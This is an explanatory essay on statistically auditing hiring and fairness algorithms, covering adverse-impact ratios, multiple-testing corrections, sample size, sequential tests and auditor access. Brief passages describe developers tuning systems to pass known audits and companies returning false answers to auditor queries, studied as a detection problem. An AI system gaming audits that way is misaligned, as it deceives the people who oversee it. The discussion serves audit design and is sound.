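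### Correcting for hundreds of tests

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about one of every twenty cases where no real difference exists. If pymetrics' models had treated all groups alike, testing 772 positions would still have produced about 39 significant differences by chance, in one direction or the other. To account for this, Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

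The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *k* with a limit of (*k*/*m*) × 0.05. She finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and declares that result and all those above it significant. With five positions it might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant without correction | Significant with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
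| 2 | 0.024 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No | No |

The second position exceeds its own limit but still counts, because the third is within its limit.

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of those tested. The headline figures (the 10.6% of positions, the 25.87% of applications, the 30.7% of applicants and the shortfall of 11,513) all use the corrected count. The correction does not affect the selection rates or impact ratios.

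The corrected count is better for estimating how common adverse impact is across a vendor's clients. But the correction doesn't show that the 54 positions it removes are free of adverse impact, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate. An applicant who challenges the one job she applied for has run only one test, so she doesn't need the correction. She would need it if her lawyer had searched all 772 positions for the worst result and then found her as a client.

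### The choice of comparison group

The pooled rates for Black and white applicants are 52.5% and 58.3%, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.90. The paper's table lists an overall ratio of 0.839 for them because it compares each group with the group that did best at each position, then averages those ratios across positions. White applicants had the highest pooled rate, so their pooled ratio is 1, but their ratio in the table is 0.962 because another group did better at some positions.

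The same thing happens in the two-job example. Group Y has a ratio of 0.625 in job A and 1 in job B, for an average of 0.81. Group X has a ratio of 1 in job A and 0.5 in job B, for an average of 0.75. Both averages are well below 1, although the pooled rates are identical. Both 0.90 and 0.839 are correct, but only 0.839 reflects disparities within positions, and even that average is a poor guide to any particular job.

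Comparing everyone with the most-selected group avoids having to decide in advance who is privileged, but it can mislead when groups are small. If a tool recommends four of five applicants from one small group and 58% of 500 white applicants, the white applicants' ratio is 0.725. That gap is not statistically significant in a z-test, since *z* is only about 1. But picking the highest rate after looking at the results still makes large gaps more likely to arise by chance, and the ordinary z-test assumes that the analyst chose the two groups beforehand.

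Splitting applicants into more groups has a similar effect. When Bommasani and colleagues divided them by both race and gender, the average ratio was 0.908 for white women and 0.922 for white men, both lower than the 0.962 for all white applicants. The tool's decisions were the same in both analyses. The ratios fell because each group is compared with the group that has the highest rate, and that rate tends to be higher when there are more groups. This probably also explains part of why 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 26% for Black applicants overall.

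### Applicants whose group is unknown

Only 40.2% of the applicants in the pymetrics data reported their race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so some answers are missing because the employer did not allow the question and others because the applicant chose not to answer. Bommasani and colleagues did not infer the missing answers, and they had no names to infer them from. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, since they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race and could not test positions where too few applicants did.

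That reasoning holds for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction. In the hiring example, the true impact ratio is 0.67. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 men and 400 of the 1,000 women state their sex, and the tool recommended 120 of those men, the same 30% rate as for all men. If it recommended 110 of the 400 women, women's selection rate appears to be 27.5% and the impact ratio 0.92. If it recommended only 50, they appear to be 12.5% and 0.42.

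An auditor can look for signs that people who answered the question differ from those who skipped it, because the tool's recommendations are on record for both groups. In the first case, the tool recommended 29% of those who answered and 22.5% of those who didn't, so the people who answered are evidently not typical. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since errors for men and women can cancel out.

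The guidelines allow the agencies to infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required data if the employer also employs fewer people from a group than the relevant labour market would suggest.

### Following applicants from job to job

Impact ratios also don't show what happens to one person who applies for several jobs. Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected the average 41.8% of applicants independently of the others, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this more carefully, using the positions' actual rejection rates. For every number of applications, they found more people rejected everywhere than independence would predict. Their most quoted figure, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected by all of them, represents only about 21 people.

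Some of this is mechanical, because Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one company. To find out whether reliance on a single vendor explained the rest, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier correspondence study that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that study matched what independent decisions would produce.

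The comparison is weaker than it looks because the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Even unrelated employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Repeated rejection is also not discrimination in the legal sense unless it correlates with race or another protected characteristic.

In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people apply to only some jobs. Among jobs that each applicant might plausibly have considered, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. It would have taken 10 if the decisions had been independent.

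### What a disparity leaves unexplained

Co-author Sarah Bana told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants inflate balloons, and she points out that risk may look different to someone living in poverty. She also suspects that the employees used to train the models were not very diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but the data cannot confirm either. A test that varies applicants' names would not help, because the models never receive a name.

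The data cannot show that the tool made hiring less fair, because the study has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The study therefore does not support the statement in Stanford HAI's summary that such tools "increase racial bias".

The vendor's earlier assurances could still have been true, because a model can pass on the vendor's test data and fail when a different mix of people applies for a particular job. Pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before release, and an audit it funded found that the seven models examined had been built under that constraint.

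In a disparate-impact case, the position-level figures would be evidence for the first step. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted performance, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. An employer that interviews only the people the tool recommends does not learn how the others would have done. Bana advises letting a random subset of applicants past the screen and tracking how they do, which would also produce evidence for the second step.

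### The tool and the hiring process around it

Bommasani and colleagues could see the tool's recommendations, but not whom the employers hired. Galdón-Clavell (2026) had the opposite problem in *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, an analyst turns it into filters and search terms, runs the search on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results to send to the employer. Galdón-Clavell had about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

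Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shares like these can be converted into an impact ratio by dividing women's share of hires by their share of candidates, then dividing the result by the same figure for men:

$$\frac{0.498/0.515}{0.502/0.485} \approx 0.93$$

That looks reassuring, but the agency does not systematically collect information on what employers do with its shortlists, so the figure comes from the stage with the poorest records. At the shortlisting stage, women did considerably worse in some kinds of vacancy:

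| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Galdón-Clavell presents this as evidence that aggregate parity masks disparities. It does, but the parity is in hiring and the disparities are in shortlisting, so the comparison changes the stage as well as the level of aggregation. Pooling all the vacancies at the shortlisting stage would probably still have revealed a gap, because analysts shortlisted women at a lower rate than men in every age band.

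Disparities offset each other more clearly in the sector figures. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies that they were shortlisted at about 0.46 times the rate of men. In healthcare, women were 70.7% of those matched and 75.6% of those shortlisted, which implies that men were shortlisted at about 0.78 times the rate of women.

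Pooling five years of records also hides changes over time. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell by half, from about 18% to 9%, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if the ratio between men's and women's rates had stayed the same.

The results for smaller groups need more caution. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the men's rate, but that is only about 10 of 285 records. For candidates from outside the European Union, the paper reports a group of 242 and says the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, which is less than one person. The two figures must refer to different things, and the comparison is unreliable until the agency's records explain them. The data include no candidates aged 55 and over, though this age group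 makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Selection rates cannot reveal the exclusion of people who never enter the records, and Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether older candidates were missing from the process or only from the data.

None of this establishes what TalentClue itself contributed. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record which filters and search terms they used or which candidates the search left out. Records of qualifications and experience were also unavailable. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts cannot be separated. She also rules out candidates' preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap because analysts do the matching, but that is hard to reconcile with her conclusion. If more women had asked for part-time work, for example, an analyst might have passed them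 over for full-time jobs.

With better records, an auditor could calculate a ratio for each stage. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible for a group of similar vacancies. The platform returns 500 of the men and 350 of the women, and analysts then shortlist 70 of each. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.70 for the platform and 1.43 for the analysts. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of 1.0 for the whole process. The 0.70 would reflect the analysts' searches as well as the software. To isolate the software's effect, the auditor could rerun the recorded searches, changing one filter or search term at a time.

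Under the guidelines, federal agencies would usually take no action against such a process, because they ordinarily do not expect an employer to evaluate the individual components if the "bottom line" for a job has no adverse impact. The guidelines describe this as a matter of enforcement discretion, and it does not help the women whom the platform never returned in its results.

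## How strong the statistical evidence must be

An impact ratio calculated from real applicants is an estimate, and another batch of applicants would have given a somewhat different estimate. The auditor therefore needs a rule for deciding what the estimate proves. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a default assumption, the *null hypothesis*, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because whoever wants to overturn either one has to supply the evidence.

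### Two opposite presumptions

Cen and Alur write the requirement as a function *g* of the system *f*, and call the system compliant if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. If the rule is that the impact ratio *r* must be at least 0.8, then *g*(*f*) = 0.8 − *r*. The auditor can start from either side of that line:

| | Presumed compliant | Presumed non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Null hypothesis** | *r* is at least 0.8 | *r* is below 0.8 |
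| **Who needs good data** | Whoever alleges a violation | The system's owner |
| **Outcome if the data are too thin** | The system passes | The system fails |
| **Error that the 5% limit controls** | Condemning a compliant system | Clearing a non-compliant one |

The choice also affects how much data the auditor will get. If the law presumes compliance, an employer can protect itself by handing over very little, because the auditor needs evidence to reject the presumption. Presuming a violation gives the employer a strong reason to share its records. Cen and Alur say the choice should depend on the context, and suggest presuming a violation where the auditor's burden would otherwise be too heavy. That is a good argument for presuming a violation wherever the employer controls the data, though doing so is hard on small employers, as the sample sizes below show.

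New York City's law on automated hiring tools does not specify whether a tool is presumed to comply. Its rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they do not name a null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that the tool complies, a compliant tool will rarely produce a significant result, however much data the auditor collects.

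### Power and sample size

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real disparity. The significance level, usually 5%, limits false alarms. *Power* is the chance of detecting a disparity of a given size if it exists, and auditors often aim for 80%. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for men and 40% for women. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[s_1(1-s_1)+s_2(1-s_2)]}{(s_1-s_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 384$$

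The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A more exact version of the formula gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 men and 390 women.

Suppose a tool recommends men 10 percentage points more often than women. If an auditor tests only 30 men and 30 women, the test's power is about 12%, so she would miss the disparity roughly seven times out of eight. Any statistically significant gap she did find would be much larger than the true one. If the tool recommended 15 of the 30 men, for example, the result would be significant only if it recommended 7 or fewer of the women, a gap of at least 27 points.

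Audits of selective tools need far larger samples. Selection rates of 5% and 4% have the same impact ratio as 50% and 40%, but detecting the difference between 5% and 4% takes about 6,700 people per group. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) defines a measure of bias based on the sample size a test would need to detect it. This measure is useful for planning an audit but is a poor guide to harm, because women are selected a fifth less often than men in both cases.

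Proving compliance takes large samples too. Suppose a tool treats men and women identically and recommends half of each. The employer needs about 315 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of showing, with a 95% interval, that the women's rate is at least 0.8 times the men's. If the tool recommends only 5% of each, the employer needs about 6,000 of each sex. If employers were presumed non-compliant until they proved otherwise, many small employers with fair tools would fail.

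A small measured disparity in a small sample proves little. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) makes this point about models that predict students' results, which are rarely tested on more than 2,000 cases. It adds that low statistical power may explain why some studies find bias and others do not. It suggests pooling data from several sites, but pooling can hide a disparity, as it did across pymetrics' positions.

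### When the data settle neither question

Suppose a tool recommends 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women. The impact ratio is 0.90, and its 95% confidence interval comes from this formula, with 1 standing for men and 2 for women:

$$\ln r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-s_1}{n_1 s_1}+\frac{1-s_2}{n_2 s_2}} = \ln 0.90 \pm 1.96 \times 0.067$$

The interval runs from about 0.79 to 1.03 when converted back from logarithms. The data do not show a disparity, because the interval includes 1, or compliance with a 0.8 floor, because it also includes values below 0.8. The tool therefore passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if the law presumes a violation.

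This case is close enough that the result also depends on the error rate. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses an *equivalence test*, which a model passes only if there is affirmative evidence that the disparity is within a set limit. An equivalence test at the 5% level conventionally uses a 90% interval because it tests each end separately. Here that interval runs from 0.81 to just above 1. The tool would therefore meet the 0.8 floor if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a tool that sits exactly at the limit, but not if she accepts only 2.5%. She has to choose the rate before she sees the data.

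With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, the 95% interval would narrow to between 0.82 and 0.99. The data would then be evidence both that women are selected at a lower rate and that their selection-rate ratio is above 0.8. The first finding concerns statistical significance, and the second concerns *practical significance*, which is whether the disparity is large enough to matter.

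Bommasani and colleagues applied the two conditions for adverse impact separately, but meeting both does not prove that the true ratio is below 0.8. If a tool recommends 250 of 500 men and 195 of 500 women, the ratio is 0.78 and *z* is 3.5, so the tool meets both conditions. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.68 to 0.90, so the data show a disparity, but the true ratio could still satisfy the four-fifths rule.

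### Certifying a system and flagging a group

Auditors often want to examine many groups at once, either to *certify* that a system performs adequately for them or to *flag* those it may be failing. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) treat these as separate tasks with different standards of proof. Their method certifies a group only if it can reject the hypothesis that the system performs inadequately for that group, and it limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate. For flags, it limits only the expected share that are false, using the same correction as Bommasani and colleagues. They justify this looser standard by arguing that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. This is reasonable if a flag only starts an investigation, but less so if a regulator publishes it as a finding.

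Cherian and Candès tried both flagging and certification on COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. They flagged groups whose *false positive rate*, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had labelled high-risk, was at least five percentage points above average. The flags covered nearly every group under 25. COMPAS's maker preferred another measure, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of people labelled high-risk who did reoffend. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this value was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. An audit can therefore certify a tool on one measure and flag it on another.

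In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) offer a faster method, ELFA, for both tasks. It gives each of the *n* cases in the data a weight *p*, and asks how unequal the weights would have to be for the weighted data to show a disparity of exactly ε:

$$\ell(\epsilon) = -2\,\max_{p_1,\dots,p_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(n p_i)$$

The weights must add up to 1. When ε equals the observed disparity, the weights can all be equal and ℓ is zero. The further ε is from the observed disparity, the more unequal the weights become and the larger ℓ gets. For a single group, the values of ε for which ℓ stays below 3.84 form a 95% confidence interval. The method doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, and it avoids the repeated resampling that slows down Cherian and Candès's approach.

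But ELFA's certificate is much weaker than theirs. ELFA tests the null hypothesis that there is no disparity at all and issues a certificate of fairness if it cannot reject that hypothesis, which treats a lack of evidence of disparity as proof of fairness. With 30 men and 30 women, a tool that recommends 50% of men and 40% of women would earn a certificate about seven times out of eight. A vendor could improve its chances of certification by supplying less data.

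Tang and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that the positive predictive value of COMPAS was between 1.8 and 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. This interval is probably too narrow, because the method estimates the white defendants' rate from the data and then treats it as exact. The simulations that checked the method's confidence intervals used a target known in advance, so they could not reveal this problem. For the 2,174 people in this comparison, an ordinary interval for the difference between two groups would extend about four points on either side of the estimate, instead of two, and would reach zero.

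ELFA flags groups using a tolerance, here one percentage point. It flagged Black men under 25 because their positive predictive value exceeded the white defendants' by more than that. The values for women under 25 and white defendants over 45 were more than a point below the overall average. The paper's abstract describes the results as differences in how often COMPAS predicted reoffending, which is a different quantity. A higher positive predictive value means that the high-risk label proved right more often, so on this measure the people with grounds for complaint are in the groups with low values.

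Three of the same researchers have since built a tolerance into the main test. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish "violation certification", which limits false accusations, from "sensitivity screening", which is designed to miss as few violations as possible. In violation certification, the auditor certifies that a system has broken the rule, whereas Cherian and Candès certify groups that the system serves adequately, so anyone given a "certified" result needs to check what the auditor certified.

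### Checking repeatedly

An employer's applicants arrive over months, and an auditor may want to test the results as they come in. Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the risk of a false alarm. If she tests a fair tool at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. She could keep that chance below 5% by running the first test at the 2.5% level, the second at 1.25% and so on, but the later tests become so strict that real disparities take longer to detect.

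A *sequential test* keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often she looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) explain theirs in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* as a game. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets on successive pairs of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman. After pair *t*, her wealth *K* is:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t^{\text{man}}-Y_t^{\text{woman}})\bigr)$$

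Each *Y* is 1 if the tool recommends the applicant and 0 otherwise, and λ is her stake, chosen before she sees the pair. With a stake of 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% when the tool recommends only the man, shrinks by 20% when it recommends only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. If the tool recommends men and women at equal rates, she can't make money on average, however she chooses her stakes. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her wealth after every pair and declare a disparity as soon as it reaches $20.

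If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the best choice is a constant stake of 0.2, which would take her to $20 after about 300 pairs on average. She doesn't know the rates, so the method adjusts the stake as results come in, and reaching $20 takes longer. In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues found that the game kept false alarms within the limit and almost always detected the disparity sooner than repeated ordinary tests with the same false-alarm rate. It also worked when they replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, but it may miss a disparity that appears briefly and then vanishes.

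The auditor can add a tolerance by splitting the stake money between two games, one for each direction of disparity. The expected wait depends mainly on the inverse square of the distance between the true gap and the tolerance. With a true gap of 10 points, a tolerance of 5 makes the wait at least four times as long as it would be with no tolerance. The games can only end in an accusation, so a year without an alarm doesn't prove that the tool complies.

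In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) add a second boundary to their test so that it can end in compliance, violation or no conclusion. They tried it on models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 5 points and at most 4,000 queries. When the gap between men and women was about 17 points, the test found the violation in every run, after about 200 queries. When the gap was about 9 points, it needed about 2,400 queries on average and was still inconclusive in 25% to 30% of runs. When they compared only people who actually earned more than $50,000, the gaps in one dataset were about 8 points, and 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive.

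For those last cases, Pitsiorlas and colleagues report that a fixed-sample test was right every time, but it examined every case in the pool they had used to calculate the true gap, so it could hardly have been wrong. Unlike the betting game, their stopping rules have no proven limit on errors. The sequential test never passed a model that broke the rule, but in one setting it wrongly failed a compliant model in 2 of 20 runs. When a result is inconclusive, the decision depends on the legal presumption.

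### Small and intersecting groups

Splitting applicants by race, sex and age together can expose a disparity that affects older Black women, for example, but it also produces very small groups. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate when a group is too small for a test to detect a disparity. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it would have to reject at least 9 members of a group of 10 before a test at the 5% level could find that the group fares worse. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, and the tool must reject all of them. A tool that rejects every group at the same 90% rate would still reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time, which is the limit for one side of a 5% test.

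Many hiring tools are that selective. If 20 older Black women apply and the tool recommends none of them, no such test can establish a disparity, and an auditor who presumes compliance will pass the tool.

When any of the counts is below 30, Ferrara and colleagues replace the usual approximation with a Bayesian calculation. It starts by treating all combinations of rates as equally plausible, then uses the data to update how plausible each one is. The resulting intervals for small groups are more trustworthy but still wide. An earlier proposal multiplied each group's disparity by its share of the population. Ferrara and colleagues object that this makes even a severe disparity against a small group look negligible.

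If a group, such as older Black women, is too small to test reliably, the auditor can collect data for longer. She should report such a group as untested instead of listing it among those that passed. Matched-input tests don't have this limit, because she can write as many applications from older Black women as she needs, but they can't replace an outcome analysis.

### Who should choose the tolerance

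Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap is statistically significant. A tolerance prevents a finding of adverse impact over such a gap, but someone has to decide how much disparity is acceptable and whether to measure it as a difference or a ratio. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would pass a tool that recommends 5% of men and 0.5% of women. The four-fifths rule limits the ratio of the two rates, but Ferrara and colleagues themselves describe it as a limit of 0.2 on the difference. The tool in the hiring example breaks the rule with a difference of only 0.1.

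In an earlier draft of their proposal, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur suggest that policymakers specify the test's parameters, so that they need not design each audit or understand every system. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* also allows regulators to set the limits. If a tool screens 100,000 women, a tolerance of 5 percentage points can mean 5,000 fewer recommendations than they would have had at the men's rate. Whether that loss is acceptable is not a statistical question, and policymakers should decide it because an auditor paid by the vendor has an obvious reason to be lenient.

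Policymakers should also set the acceptable error rates. (Cen and Alur use "tolerance" to mean the permitted rate of false alarms, not the permitted disparity.) An audit with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power has a 5% chance of a false accusation and a 20% chance of missing a violation. This favours the system's owner, whereas Cherian and Candès treat a missed violation as the worse error. Where no law fixes these rates, the auditor should write them down before seeing any results and publish the full confidence interval, so that readers can apply a stricter limit.

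## What the auditor needs to see

The auditor needs the right data for these calculations, but the system's owner usually controls most of it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete view. A company's staff know the most about the technology, while outsiders often see behaviour in real use that controlled tests miss.

### What each kind of access can show

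To run a matched-input test, an auditor only needs to query the system with cases of her choice and record the outputs. The test can support the claim that the tool lowers a résumé's score when the name changes, but it cannot show how real applicants fared, whether the scores predict job performance, or what the vendor intended.

Query access also varies in how much of the output the auditor sees. Pitsiorlas and colleagues distinguish between seeing only decisions, scores, or logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. With scores or logits, their test compares group averages as a proxy for selection rates, which can mislead. Suppose half the men score 80 and half score 40, every woman scores 60, and the cut-off is 70. Both groups average 60, but the tool recommends half the men and none of the women. An auditor who gets scores therefore also needs the cut-off.

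Records of real decisions can establish a disparity among actual applicants, the first step of a disparate-impact case. If they also show how the people hired later performed, they are relevant to the second step. They cannot show whether a name by itself changed anyone's result. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American enforcement actions and finds that the available records varied greatly. The law requires mortgage lenders to report their lending data, so applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite a regulator's research based on public figures. The insurer Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so when it settled a case over allegedly discriminatory premiums, nobody could use its files to identify the people to notify.

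Training data can reveal a likely source of bias, such as performance reviews that rate women lower for the same work. But Cen and Alur stress that the same data can produce many models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness. Skewed data is therefore a reason to test the finished system, but it cannot replace the test.

The code and design documents show what the developers designed the model to optimize. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose news feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes and so amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had read the formula earlier could have asked for a justification. In a hiring tool, the code might reveal that sex is an input, which would matter greatly in a disparate-treatment case. The design also shows how the parts fit together. For example, a tool might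 sort applicants into job categories, score the applicants in each category with a separate model and then apply a cut-off. A Title VII claimant has to identify a particular practice, and a plan of the system would help her decide which part to challenge, although it would not show how that part behaves.

An auditor who has the trained model and its data can also look for proxies. Upstart is a lending platform whose model uses information about borrowers' education. In 2020, a campaign group reported that applicants from minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that the monitor looked for inputs that helped the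 model solely or largely because they correlated with a protected characteristic. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that this was why they were useful to the model. It also warned that the model might combine harmless inputs into a proxy internally, which its method would not detect, so even an auditor with this much access could not prove that the model contained no proxies.

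Documents and interviews with staff are the best evidence of intent and of how carefully the developers worked. They can show whether anyone knew about a disparity, what tests the company ran and what it did about the results. They cannot establish how the system behaves, and they are often incomplete. Chien and colleagues report that even when an agency uses its legal powers to demand information, companies often give partial or inconsistent answers, either because their documentation is poor or because they are withholding information. *Auditing algorithms: the existing landscape, role of regulators and future outlook* (2022), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, also lists inconsistent documentation from clients among the obstacles auditors face.

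### Is query access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data, training procedure or untrained model design can produce many different finished systems, so findings about any of these may not hold for the system the company releases. Queries test the finished system directly. They also let an auditor test hypothetical applicants before launch and reuse one test across several vendors, without seeing anybody's code. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without being able to inspect every component.

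They concede that such a test cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. A company may not learn from it how to fix a problem, and someone the system has harmed may not get what she needs to seek a remedy. They recommend further access for these purposes.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) appear to take the opposite view in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that no auditor can try every input, so the results depend on the ones she picks. With black-box access alone, she cannot study a system's components separately, and a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the flaw. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have "white-box" access to a model's inner workings and "outside-the-box"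 access to documents, data and code. Access to the inner workings lets an auditor calculate which changes to an input would make the model fail, instead of guessing.

Much of this dispute arises because Cen and Alur ask what every audit needs, while Casper and colleagues ask what a rigorous audit needs. Query access can be necessary without being sufficient, and Cen and Alur say that it is not always enough.

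The two papers also address different failures. Casper and colleagues are largely concerned with rare ones, such as an unusual prompt that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. An auditor could send a million harmless prompts and never find it. A selection rate, by contrast, is an average, and an auditor can estimate it with a known margin of error from a large enough random sample of applicants, however the model works. Most of the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues describe would add little to that estimate.

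Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about how far an auditor can trust a system's answers. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters can misreport their preferences. The guarantee holds only if the company does not interfere, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as a problem for future work, so Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument.

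They also differ on what the norm should be. Cen and Alur doubt that audits meant for many systems can be tailored to the details of each. Casper and colleagues worry that query-only audits will become the accepted standard and give the public false confidence.

The best evidence on the dispute comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, in which Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps with different tasks. For the first task, they trained 1,650 small models with varying gaps between two groups' average predictions. They then trained another neural network, acting as the auditor, to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries. Access to the models' inner layers reduced the auditor's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Making the auditing network larger reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and with the larger networks, additional queries reduced it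 by 0.04 to 0.10.

The second task was to detect a dishonest company. When the auditor submitted a case, the company sometimes returned the model's answer to a different case. An auditing network that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. On the scale Goyal and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, access to the model's raw score and all its inner layers raised the detectors' average from 0.50 to about 0.69.

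These models had only five inputs, so the numbers won't carry over to a commercial hiring tool, and a detector that scores 0.69 would make many mistakes. But the pattern makes sense, because an auditor can measure a gap in outputs from the outputs alone but can't use them to tell a plausible false answer from a true one. So queries and good records are enough to measure a disparity in a discrimination audit, provided the auditor has some other reason to believe the answers are genuine.

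### Finding a less discriminatory alternative

In the last step of a disparate-impact case, the claimant has to point to a less discriminatory model that the employer could have used. Queries can help estimate the error and disparity of the employer's current model, but they are not enough to identify an alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why one often exists. Many models can be equally accurate overall while selecting different people, and some of them will have a smaller disparate impact. Training data is weak evidence about any one system for the same reason.

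The easiest proof that a less discriminatory model is possible would be a competing product that works as well with a smaller disparity. Without one, somebody usually has to train new models. Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, had the access to do this. It found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a lower rate, then identified an alternative that would probably have reduced the disparity while remaining viable for the business. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Relman Colfax recommended applying the same methods to later versions instead of adopting that alternative.

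Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations of its monitor, Relman Colfax, but they never agreed on when an alternative model performs comparably to the original. Suppose a hiring tool predicts job performance correctly 80% of the time, give or take one point, and an alternative scores 79.5%. The monitor would treat the two as comparable because the difference falls within the uncertainty. Upstart objected that this approach would reduce accuracy unacceptably and offered its own alternative, whose benefits the monitor did not validate. The monitor acknowledged that a court might require measured performance to be exactly equal, but warned that companies would then rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model.

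The monitor has the stronger argument, because a difference smaller than the measurement error is poor evidence of a loss to the business. Upstart's concern would be justified if the lender compared alternatives with the latest model at every update, because small losses could then add up. Comparing each alternative with a fixed benchmark would prevent that.

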